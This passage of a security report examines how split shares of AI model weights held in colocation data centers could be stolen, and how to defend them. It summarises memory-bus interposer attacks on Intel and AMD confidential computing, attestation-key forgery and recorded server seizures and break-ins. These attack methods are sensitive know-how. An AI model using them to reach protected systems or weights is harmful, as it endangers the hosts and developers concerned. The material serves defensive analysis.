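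Splitting the weights may conflict with the design's rules for isolated systems that hold a model. Each system must stay in one facility and send out data only at a limited rate, with larger transfers traveling on encrypted disks, but share holders exchange large numbers of messages while they run a model. The draft doesn't specify whether each share counts as protected weights. If it does, those limits could make the computation impractically slow; if not, the Red Zone rules might not apply to the shares at all.

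MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a research training program, mentions a next version of the SL5 standard, research called "AI705", and hands-on tests of data center components. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft and on a separate RAND standard for SL3 at its workshop on AI data center security. An SL3 standard might help ordinary holders of weight shares sooner, since it would address insiders without requiring a room built for intelligence secrets.

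### Standards that leave out the shared building

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) avoids the shared operator by assuming a building with a single user. It proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running finished models, with one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, but it now says companies can build these sites with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

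A site of this kind has no neighboring tenants and allows little ordinary remote-hands work. It is mainly an alternative to splitting the weights, since it protects a model by securing the whole facility. RAND's summary doesn't discuss holders of weight shares, and the limited connectivity would make it hard for several such sites to run a split model together.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares common standards, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and several from NIST, with the needs of data centers that train leading AI models. It concludes that these standards work well in the settings they were made for but weren't designed for AI training. For example, they don't treat model weights and checkpoints (copies saved during training) as a distinct kind of critical asset. They also rarely recommend enough protection against eavesdropping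 on the electromagnetic signals that equipment emits.

The Foundation for American Innovation limits its analysis to training sites with one owner and one tenant. It counts sophisticated insiders among the threats, but its near-term recommendations cover networks, firmware, checkpoints and incident response, and include no rule for an operator's technicians. It acknowledges that other ownership models and serving finished models make the problem much more complicated. Both complications would apply to a split model served from rented cages.

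NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the personnel to a related project. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) is meant as a foundation for best practices on physical security that the group has not yet written.

### The abandoned US rule and the laws in force

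The US nearly set binding conditions for storing model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put export controls on the weights of unreleased models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Shah and Feldman, the rule also restricted where companies could store weights and required safeguards at the data centers involved. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department announced it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it.

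The department also drafted restrictions on the sale of Chinese equipment for US data centers, which would have addressed tampered hardware, but the administration shelved them in early 2026, Shah and Feldman report. Shah and Feldman also suggest baseline standards for facility access, personnel screening and the inspection of incoming hardware. These would cover the short-term contractors who, they write, often swap servers in shared data centers.

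As of late 2026, the US has no general law on physical security in commercial data centers, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called in June for federal baselines on cyber and physical security. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum from the same month directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, including by vetting personnel. That help could make the SL5 clearances more credible, but it might not extend to a colocation operator's staff.

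Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The law lets each developer choose its own controls, so a developer could comply without finding out which colocation operators house the servers that hold the pieces of its split weights.

The UK named data centers critical national infrastructure in 2024, but that alone created no new security duties. A bill introduced in November 2025 covers most data centers of at least one megawatt, but its detailed requirements depend on further regulations.

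The EU has the most binding rules. Under its NIS2 cybersecurity law, data center companies must control entry, monitor their premises for unauthorized access and run background checks on staff whose roles call for it. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act doesn't mention shared operators, but a developer with split weights would struggle to call its protection adequate without knowing who could reach the shares.

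European financial law comes closest to treating a shared operator as a risk in itself. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to consider whether important contracts make them too dependent on one technology supplier or on closely connected ones. In November 2025, European supervisors named Equinix's and Digital Realty's European businesses among 19 suppliers critical to the financial sector. The supervisors can now examine the physical security of both companies' data centers. This power is meant to protect banks from disruption, and the supervisors don't have to check whether one technician can enter two particular cages.

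## Laboratory attacks by people with access to the hardware, and the defenses

A technician who gets into a share holder's cage still has to get the share out of a machine. How hard that is depends mostly on whether the server is running and where the holder keeps the encryption keys.

### Drives, idle servers and running servers

A disk drive is the easiest thing to carry out of a cage, but an encrypted drive can't be read without its key. Some servers get their disk key from a chip on their own motherboard each time they start, so someone who steals the whole machine also gets the key, though they still have to get past the login. If the server must instead request the key from a key server in another city, whoever holds the key can refuse to release it.

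A server loses almost everything in memory when its power is cut, but chilled memory chips retain data for a short time. Attackers have recovered encryption keys by cooling the chips, cutting the power and reading what was left. Memory encryption stops this because the chips hold only scrambled data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's version of confidential computing, therefore includes technicians with access to switched-off hardware among the people a customer doesn't have to trust.

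A running server is more exposed because it must keep the share or its key accessible. Confidential computing reduces that exposure, but Asad and colleagues explain that it relies on the company hosting the server not to attack the hardware. In a public cloud, that company usually also runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines for different customers. AMD's design therefore assumes that a company that might misuse the hypervisor will not attack the hardware.

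In colocation, the operator hosts the hardware and the tenant manages the software. Confidential computing can protect a weight share from the tenant's system administrators, or from those of a neocloud in between, but this protection depends on the colocation operator not tampering with the hardware.

### How much a thief has to carry

Splitting a trillion-weight model into 64-bit shares gives each holder 8 terabytes of data (10^12 × 8 bytes). The original model takes up one or two terabytes, at one or two bytes per weight, so each share is four to eight times as large.

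That size is an obstacle to theft over the internet. At 100 megabits per second, copying the share takes more than a week, and the tenant can monitor or limit the connection. Someone in the building doesn't need the internet. At 100 gigabits per second, a common speed between servers, the copy takes about eleven minutes, and manufacturers sell single drives that can hold all of it. The share's size therefore gives little protection against a person on site, and its safety depends on encryption.

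The first of two shares is only random numbers, so to save space the developer might send the first company a 32-byte key and let its machines generate the 8 terabytes from it. A thief would then need only those 32 bytes from the first company.

A share's size matters more to someone who wants to read it directly from AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that an Nvidia B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory. The share would fill at least 44 of these chips, or six servers with eight chips each, and a device attached to one server would capture only part of it. A thief with a choice would rather steal a key, and researchers mainly recovered keys in the 2025 attacks.

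### Three attacks on the memory bus

The memory bus is the set of wires between a processor and its memory modules. Confidential computing encrypts the data on these wires but can leave the memory addresses unencrypted. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that someone who recorded these addresses could see which parts of memory a protected program was using. The equipment for such attacks cost an estimated $170,000, so they seemed feasible only for laboratories and intelligence services.

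In 2025, researchers published three much cheaper attacks. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacks targeted Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

| Attack | Systems | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
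|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

Underhill (2025) reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Its interposer reads memory traffic without changing the data. *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, a news summary, reports that extracting the key takes about 45 minutes.

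Battering RAM is an active attack. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts. The attacker later flips a switch that makes it redirect protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reported that this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. AMD had responded to BadRAM, a related attack from 2024, by checking at startup whether two addresses lead to the same place. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that Battering RAM evades this check because the interposer still behaves normally at startup. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, names data center maintenance staff as one possible route to the motherboard and says the attack leaves no trace.

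*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the WireTap attack to DDR5 memory, which is used in most servers a share holder would buy today. The researchers built their interposer from second-hand parts and tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all its security updates, so a tenant couldn't have prevented the attack by patching its servers.

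The attack also needed control of the operating system. An Intel server turns on these protections only if it has at least eight memory modules, with two channels each, and the team's equipment could record only one channel. So Chuang and colleagues modified the kernel, the core of the operating system, to put the data they wanted on that channel. The modified kernel also forced data out of the processor's internal storage and onto the wires, and paused the protected program at the right moments.

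A dishonest cloud company has that control because it runs the host's software, but a colocation operator normally doesn't. Someone acting through the operator would also have to break into the tenant's software or restart the server with different software. The tenant may have blocked such a restart and would probably notice it. The TEE.fail result is therefore much more worrying for a weight share on a neocloud's servers than for one on the share holder's own servers in a rented cage.

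### Why encrypted memory leaks

The encryption in these servers is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address twice gives the same encrypted result. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and an observer sees the encrypted forms 7C and E1. The observer can't decrypt either one, but after learning once that 7C meant "yes", they can read that address from then on.

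Chuang and colleagues used the same idea against digital signatures. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the signer has a private key d and picks a fresh secret number k for each message. The signature contains two public numbers, r and s, where

s = (h + r·d) / k

and h is a number computed from the message. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to get the private key:

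d = (s·k − h) / r

The processor works through k a few bits at a time, and for each piece it fetches an entry from a small table in memory. The observer records the encrypted form of every entry as the program fills the table. When the program reads an entry back, the observer recognizes it and learns a few bits of k. A single signature was enough to reveal Intel's attestation key.

An older version of SGX for personal computers avoided this by changing the encryption on every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel gave up that protection to support a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026, partly because the older, safer design reduced performance so much.

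Weight shares resist the passive form of the attack. Building a dictionary of encrypted values works only when the data has few possible values, which Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) calls low-entropy data. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for two 64-bit shares. Because the shares are random, each block could take any of 2^128 values, too many for a dictionary to cover. A passive observer would learn almost nothing from the shares and would have to target a key instead. The randomness doesn't protect against an active device like Battering RAM's.

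### What a stolen attestation key opens

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the chip and the software running on it. A share holder can keep a disk key on a server that checks the attestation and releases the key only to a genuine, protected machine running approved software. Someone with a stolen attestation key can forge this statement for an ordinary, unprotected computer, and a server that relies only on attestation will send that computer the disk key.

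Forged processor attestations also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, although Chuang and colleagues did not extract any key from an Nvidia chip. A confidential AI server presents two attestations, one for the processor and one for the graphics chips (GPUs), but nothing reliable tied the two to one machine. With a forged processor attestation, the team could therefore present a GPU attestation from a different computer as its own. It then ran a language model application without any protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

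Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that gave the same master key to all the computers that validate its transactions. They extracted a private key from one computer and used it to get the master key. Similarly, if a share holder encrypted the disks of all six servers with one key, a thief could get that key from whichever server was easiest to attack.

A thief with a forged attestation also needs a network connection to the key server, which may require a password or accept only chips on a list. Such a list stops a forgery that uses a key from the thief's own machine, but not necessarily one that uses a key from the share holder's server, because that server's chip is on the list.

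Some attestation keys are vulnerable without physical access. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, that extracts the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. Asad and colleagues note that an attacker with this secret can forge attestations for those chips. The attack mainly helps people who control a server's software, such as a neocloud's administrators, but it also makes an attestation from any Milan server weak evidence.

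### Attacks the chipmakers exclude

Intel and AMD don't dispute these results. In its notice on TEE.fail, Intel repeats its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to the press article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

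After Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and said some Xeon processors have another memory encryption feature that can add protection, SecurityWeek reported. The researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the underlying weakness.

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for the customer they had in mind, a cloud company that guards its own buildings but may have a compromised hypervisor. It is much less helpful to a share holder that hopes the hardware will make up for weak control over who enters its cage, because the hardware's guarantee depends on that control. Asad and colleagues write that physical attacks need a different and substantially more expensive defense, which the host generally provides, and in colocation the host is the operator.

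AMD has narrowed the gap slightly. Its processors now include the result of the startup check in their attestations, so a remote customer can refuse a server that hasn't passed it. AMD also added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of memory. That blocks the software version of the dictionary attack, but TEE.fail reads the wires directly and still worked on a Zen 5 system with ciphertext hiding.

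### AI chips

Most of a weight share would sit in GPU memory while the model runs. The GPU's memory chips are in the same package as its processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. The cables and connectors around the GPU are easier to reach. *CloakLM* describes an earlier attack, Hermes, in which an observer reconstructed a neural network without loss from the traffic on PCIe, the link between a server's main processor and its GPUs. The same method might recover a share of a split model as it loads.

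Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts that link, the commands sent over it and the NVLink connections between GPUs. Sources disagree on whether it also encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there, while *CloakLM* says the chip only controls access to that memory and stores the weights unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and say they didn't test any security property, so a share holder would be wise to plan for *CloakLM*'s account. Even if *CloakLM* is right, a thief would have to probe the chip itself or get around its firmware, rather than swap a memory module.

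*CloakLM* reports that most models run without confidential computing, partly because of the slowdown, which it puts at 10–20%. Asad and Grunseid found that a well-configured system on B200 chips loses only about 1–3% when serving a model, although standard software lost 30–40% because of avoidable settings. Performance is therefore becoming a weaker reason to leave the links unprotected. But Asad and Grunseid tested on one physical host, so their results don't show the slowdown for a share spread over six servers.

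Newer hardware should help with that. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain covering all 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, including the links between them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) put the first deliveries in the second half of 2026. Even if each GPU had only as much memory as a B200, one rack could hold the whole 8-terabyte share, so no traffic within the share holder's system would have to cross an unprotected cable in the hall. Nvidia's exclusion of physical attacks still matters, because one operator houses the entire rack.

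*CloakLM*'s own defense scrambles where the weights sit in GPU memory, so someone who captures the raw contents gets the right numbers in the wrong order. This should work well for split weights, because adding the 81 from the earlier example to another weight's share gives a meaningless number. The scrambling doesn't protect against someone who also obtains the list of locations, and *CloakLM* presents it as a way to make theft harder, not as a guarantee of secrecy.

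### A short job and a long one

A technician replacing a faulty memory module has an ordinary reason to switch off a server and handle the slot where an interposer would go. How long an attack would then take is uncertain. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, puts TEE.fail at $1,000 and 15 minutes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a press report calling it a three-minute attack. The two times probably cover different steps, and neither comes from a test in a working colocation building with a tenant watching.

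Even if the technician installs the recording equipment quickly, someone else would have to take control of the server's kernel, because the technician has no account on the server. The equipment has to stay connected while the protected program runs, and a technician who doesn't want to leave it in the cage has to return to remove it. The attack then has to succeed again at the second share holder. For a lone technician, the memory-bus attacks seem to add little to r, the chance of getting a given share once inside the building.

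On a short visit, simpler thefts are more likely, such as taking an unencrypted drive and reporting it as faulty, or recording the traffic on an unencrypted cable. Encrypting drives and links removes these two easiest methods and is cheap compared with losing the weights.

An outsider who controls the tenant's kernel but can't read a protected virtual machine could use a forged work order to get an honest technician to install a module with an interposer attached. Neither person alone would have the necessary access.

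The operator as a company has more options. It can buy the same server model and practice on it for months, schedule a power outage to explain a restart, keep a server on a bench for days, and install parts it has altered beforehand. Officials with a legal order and the operator's cooperation would have much the same options. Confidential computing mainly delays either of them, and r could be high unless the tenant notices a restart and cuts off the keys.

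A share holder can treat an unplanned restart as a sign of possible tampering, because fitting an interposer between a memory module and its slot normally means shutting the server down. The holder's key server could withhold a new key after any unplanned restart, or after anyone has opened the case, until one of the holder's own engineers has inspected the machine. Like refusing remote hands, this suits a holder with a few servers and a spare better than a neocloud with thousands.

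Buying different brands of server for the two cages gives only limited protection. TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD, and the kit records traffic on a type of memory module that both use. An attacker would still have to redo the software part of the attack for each brand.

### Whether access to the hall means access to the weights

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built its servers to give its own staff as little access as possible. Its Nitro System puts storage, networking and management on separate cards that AWS designed, and the main machine has no login for employees. Engineers manage it through a restricted set of logged commands, none of which reads a customer's memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the architecture and reported in 2023 that it found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

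Critics on the forum LessWrong, including Oliver Habryka, argued in 2025 that a developer's weights can't be more secure than the companies that host them, because insiders at those companies control the machines. On this view, software restrictions aren't enough to protect the weights from someone who works for the company that owns the hardware.

NCC Group's review is good evidence that an AWS engineer at a keyboard can't simply copy a customer's model. But it reviewed a design and examined claims about logins and management commands, so it provides little evidence about someone with a server on a workbench. The critics are right about a company that has time, spare parts and the ability to change its own systems, but their argument doesn't show that anyone who can walk into the hall can take the weights. TEE.fail needed both a device in the memory slot and control of the kernel, and Nitro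 is designed to deny people that control.

When a weight share is on AWS servers in a rented building, different companies have physical access and software access. The building's operator can touch the machine but can't log in or easily buy a Nitro server to practice on. AWS designs the Nitro cards and approves the software that runs on them. The operator would therefore need help from inside AWS or a flaw in Nitro, whereas AWS wouldn't need the operator. A share holder that rents from a neocloud without a comparable system has less protection against someone who combines both kinds of access.

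### Proving where a server is

An ordinary attestation identifies the chip but not its location, so a stolen server can still produce a valid one outside the data center. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to add evidence of location using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records what software a machine loaded at startup.

The data center's owner issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers. When a customer asks for proof, the protected virtual machine supplies the processor's attestation, and the TPM supplies its own signed record. The customer checks both signatures and compares the measurements of the startup software that the two share. This ties both pieces of evidence to one physical machine, so a thief can't combine a genuine attestation from a machine elsewhere with a genuine TPM record from the data center.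 Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't yet record enough about running software for the same method.

*TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, is simpler. Every processor with confidential computing has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the chipmaker's certificate. The organization that manages the server signs a certificate for that identifier, and the customer checks that the identifiers match. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds to get a signed record from a TPM. The organization can revoke its certificate when it sells the server or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chipmaker.

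Intel is developing its own version. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's design has the advantage of also covering AMD and Arm processors.

These methods could warn the developer of a split model that two shares are about to be in the same operator's building, which company filings don't do. Suppose the developer will release a share only to a server whose certificate names its building and operator. Share holder A presents a certificate for operator X's building, and share holder B presents one for operator Y's. If B later moves its share into X's building, B's certificate no longer matches the share's location, and the developer finds out before the share arrives.

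That would require more detailed certificates than the current designs provide. In *Proof of Cloud*, the cloud company issues them. A certificate from Google would confirm that a server is Google's but might not identify the building or the company whose guards control the door. *TEE Anchor* names the organization that manages the machine, which in a rented hall could be the tenant. The colocation operator would have to sign too, and someone would have to make sure a server doesn't keep its old certificate after a move.

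Location evidence doesn't solve the problem of a dishonest operator. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a disinterested third party because they assume its owner would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain from a physical attack. That assumption is plausible for a typical customer's data, but a leading model's weights might be valuable enough for the gain to exceed the loss, and the assumption doesn't apply when a government orders the owner to act. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines and leaves the security of those machines to the organization.

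If an attacker stole a key inside an approved building, the attestations forged with it would carry the identifier of a chip that really is in the right place, and *TEE Anchor* would accept them until someone revoked the certificate. Chuang and colleagues recommend location checks and lists of approved processors because these measures keep secrets away from machines whose holders are unknown. If A's and B's servers are both in X's building, X can certify both truthfully and still attack both, but the developer would see X's name on both certificates and could refuse to put the second share there.

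### Heat and power

Tenants in the same building share power lines and cooling, and both leak some information about what their neighbors are doing. In experiments published in 2017 and 2018, Mohammad Islam, Shaolei Ren and colleagues showed that a tenant could estimate other tenants' power use from the heat reaching its own servers and from small ripples in the voltage of the shared supply. They were studying sabotage, in which a tenant adds a sudden load when its neighbors are near the building's power limit to try to cause an outage.

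These signals are far too coarse to reveal a weight share. Even an error-free channel leaking a thousand bits per second would take about 2,000 years to transmit 8 terabytes. A disk key is much shorter, but recovering one from power use generally requires measurements taken close to the chip, not for a whole rack.

The signals could still help a thief find the right cages. Two share holders that run one model together work on the same requests at the same time, so their power use may rise and fall together. An operator that meters both cages could look for this pattern even if neither tenant had told it what the servers were for. The share holders could hide the pattern by keeping their machines equally busy around the clock, but they would pay more for electricity.

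## Recorded seizures, interceptions, break-ins and thefts in shared facilities

There is no public case of one colocation operator, or anyone acting through it, taking weight shares or model weights from two tenants. But people have reached tenants' machines in shared data centers for other purposes, using warrants, stolen logins, a false name and a power saw. These cases give some evidence of how many tenants one intrusion can reach and how the tenants find out.

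In the colocation cases, the victims owned their machines and rented the space. In the other cases, they rented the servers too, so a hosting company already controlled the hardware. The rented-server cases are weaker evidence about the security of colocation cages, but they resemble the situation of a developer that rents from a neocloud.

| Case | What the victims rented | Customers reached | How they found out |
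|---|---|---|---|
| Core IP, Dallas, 2009 | Colocation space | About 50 businesses | Their service stopped |
| DigitalOne, Virginia, 2011 | Servers | At least 120 companies | Their websites went down |
| May First and Riseup, New York, 2012 | Colocation space | One server with over 300 email accounts | The server stopped responding |
| jabber.ru, Germany, 2023 | Servers from two companies | One service | An interceptor's certificate expired |
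| GDS and ST Telemedia, 2021–2023 | Colocation space | About 3,200 customer records | Warnings and forced password changes |
| Canadian Bitcoins, Ottawa, 2013 | Colocation space | One company | About 150 bitcoins vanished |
| C I Host, Chicago, 2005–2007 | Colocation space | Several companies | Their servers went offline |

### Seizures under a warrant

On April 2, 2009, FBI agents with a search warrant raided Core IP Networks' space in a Dallas carrier hotel, a building where many network carriers connect. They seem to have taken every server, according to *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009). About 50 businesses kept equipment there. Three weeks earlier, the FBI had raided Crydon, another Texas data center. Its owner told Data Center Knowledge that it housed more than 300 customers. Both customer counts come from the owners, who had reason to stress the damage.

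Zetter (2009) reported from court records that the investigation began when AT&T and Verizon complained that some data center customers hadn't paid their bills. An affidavit also named Core IP and its owner, whom prosecutors later charged. Agents who suspect an operator can't easily rely on it to identify the right machines, which puts all its tenants at risk.

An FBI spokesman said his understanding was that agents took everything because the machines were connected to each other. If two companies each hold a share of a model's weights and run the model together, their servers are connected too, perhaps by a cable across the same room. A warrant aimed at one company could easily lead agents to take both companies' servers.

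Liquid Motors, which managed inventory for car dealers, asked a federal court to make the FBI return its servers, but the court refused (Zetter, 2009, *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI*). So a company that holds a share of split model weights can't count on getting a seized machine back quickly, even if nobody suspects the company of anything.

DigitalOne, based in Switzerland, leased space in a data center in Reston, Virginia, and rented servers there to its own clients. The FBI raided the data center at 1:15 a.m. on June 21, 2011, when DigitalOne had no employees on site, according to Kopytoff (2011), in *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*. The building's operator told DigitalOne about the raid three hours later and gave it an agent's name and phone number. Until then, DigitalOne's chief executive thought the problem was a technical fault.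 DigitalOne at first declined to tell Curbed, a publisher whose websites had gone down, what had happened.

Those three hours matter for split weights because a share holder may plan to withhold its keys, or to ask the other holders to refresh their shares, as soon as someone takes a server. The operator may not call until much later, so the share holder can act in time only if its own systems treat the loss of contact as a possible seizure.

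DigitalOne's chief executive said FBI agents were after one client and had the information to find its servers. They took whole enclosures instead, perhaps believing each was a single server. An enclosure of this type holds about a dozen thin servers. The chief executive counted at least 120 companies whose sites were down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011).

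Two uninvolved customers lost servers, but only Pinboard's held its data. The bookmarking site lost its main database server, with a full copy of its data, for about a day. In Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011), its founder wrote that the FBI could easily crack the stored passwords. He had no reason to believe the warrant covered his site, and he couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at the data. Instapaper's founder at first thought the FBI had nearly all of his data too. DigitalOne later told him that his server's drives were in a separate enclosure, which the agents had left behind, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011). That was luck, but a share holder can get the same protection by encrypting its drives and keeping the key elsewhere.

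On April 18, 2012, the FBI made a narrower seizure in New York, taking one server from colocation space shared by two activist internet providers, May First/People Link and Riseup. The server belonged to an Italian group and ran an anonymous remailer, a program that strips the sender's details from messages. Someone had used it to email bomb threats to the University of Pittsburgh. FBI agents visited May First's office, returned the next day with a subpoena and took the server under a warrant a week later, according to the digital rights group EFF, which advised May First.

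Agents took only that server. May First and Riseup checked their other machines in the building and found no sign of interference, according to May First/People Link's *April 18, 2012 FBI Server Seizure*. Their contract let the colocation company cooperate with law enforcement under a policy that the company could change at any time. The FBI seems to have gained little from the seizure. Riseup (2012) said the server's main file system was encrypted and the remailer stored no data, and EFF reported that the threats continued.

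Nobody warned the providers that FBI agents would seize the anonymous remailer server. Riseup noticed that it wasn't responding, and technicians who went to check found it gone, according to Boing Boing's *Hidden camera records FBI returning snatched anonymous remailer server* (2012). The providers then installed a small camera, which filmed the FBI returning the server about two weeks after the raid. A tenant's own camera can record a visit that the operator doesn't announce, but this one was installed too late to record the seizure.

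A server that is taken and later returned may have been altered. After officials took two web servers used by the news network Indymedia in 2004, EFF checked the returned machines before they went back online, according to RCFP, a press freedom group. Someone holding a share of the weights would probably do better to replace such a server, since buying a new machine is easier than finding a small device on a memory module.

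### An interception at two companies at once

Jabber.ru is a Russian instant messaging service that moved its servers to Germany to avoid surveillance at home. It rented one physical server from Hetzner and two virtual ones from Linode. On October 16, 2023, its administrator connected to the service and received a warning that its certificate, the digital document that proves a server's identity, had expired, even though none of the certificates on the server had.

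ValdikSS (2023), in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode*, traced the warning to a machine that someone had placed between the users and the servers. The machine presented its own certificate, decrypted the users' messages and passed them on. The interceptor could also alter messages or send new ones from any account that connected through the machine. The investigators confirmed about 90 days of interception, from July 21 to October 19, and thought it might have begun in April.

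The evidence points to the hosting companies' networks rather than a break-in on the servers. The administrator and his helpers found no malicious software, and traffic to one of the Linode machines passed through an extra device. The Hetzner server lost its network connection for 19 seconds on July 18, at about the time someone obtained new certificates in the service's name. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates automatically, probably granted them because anyone who controls a server's traffic can pass its checks.

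Who ordered the interception is less certain. ValdikSS presumes that German police required both companies to set it up, and considers a simultaneous intrusion into both networks much less likely. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* reports that neither company nor the German government gave an explanation when asked. If ValdikSS is right, this is an example of one government compelling two separate operators.

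Hetzner and Linode owned the machines and ran the networks, so the case isn't evidence about cages. As far as anyone knows, the interceptor did not copy a disk or read a server's memory. The closest equivalent in colocation would be a device on a cable in the meet-me room.

Such a device could still weaken a split model's security by defeating share refreshing. In the earlier example, a thief who copied the 81 last month and now reads the 30 off the cable can update the stolen share without entering either cage again. Ordinary link encryption wouldn't prevent this if the companies accepted any certificate from a public issuer, as jabber.ru's users did. The companies should exchange keys directly at the start and reject all others. Similarly, end-to-end encryption protected jabber.ru's users only if both people in a conversation had verified each other's keys.

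### Stolen logins and a false name

Between 2021 and 2023, intruders collected logins for the customer portals of two large Asian operators. Resecurity's *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* describes the campaign without naming the operators, but press reports in February 2023 identified them as GDS in China and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres in Singapore. Resecurity estimates that the intruders took more than 2,000 records from one operator and about 1,210 from the other. They probably got in through a flaw in a helpdesk or ticketing system, so a single weakness exposed many tenants.

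The portals could probably have given an intruder physical access to equipment. Several of those that the intruders tried to enter could be used to request remote hands, change access permissions and arrange for equipment to be moved in or out. Resecurity found that one intruder had looked into which customers could use remote hands. The same intruder had a list of security cameras with fairly simple passwords, and had taken over an internal email account that staff used to register visitors. Someone with all of that might have been able to register a fake engineer and watch the visit on camera.

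Resecurity doesn't report that anyone placed such an order or entered a building. Some logins may have lacked permission for remote hands, and guards might have stopped a stranger at the door. But the stolen records also included phone numbers and references to ID cards. Resecurity thinks the operator used these details to verify its customers, so a caller who knew them would have sounded more convincing.

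Resecurity first warned the two operators in September 2021, but they did not begin forcing customers to change their passwords until around January 2023. Some of the affected customers told Resecurity they had never heard of the incident. Resecurity sells security services, some of the victims were its clients, and part of its information came from talking to the intruder, so its account is better evidence that the logins leaked than of how anyone used them.

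The campaign also crossed from one operator to another. An American data center company was a customer of one of the breached operators, and stolen logins belonging to its staff gave access to another data center's portal. A holder of one weight share that chose the American company to avoid the Asian operator might have been less separate from that operator than the contracts implied.

On October 1, 2013, an impostor without a login opened the sales chat on the website of Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, and claimed to own the exchange Canadian Bitcoins, which had servers at a data center in Ottawa. The support worker never asked for proof of identity during the nearly two-hour conversation. The worker went into the exchange's locked enclosure, plugged in a laptop and gave the impostor access to the servers, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Bitcoin Exchange Blames Data Center Provider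 for $100,000 Theft*. The thief took about 150 bitcoins.

The locks worked as intended, because the person who opened them was allowed to. A request made through the chat was exempt from the checks that the real owner faced when he visited. According to CryptoCoinsNews, he had to call two hours ahead, use a key card, pass a retinal scan and two more sets of locked doors, and then enter a code for the padlock on his cage.

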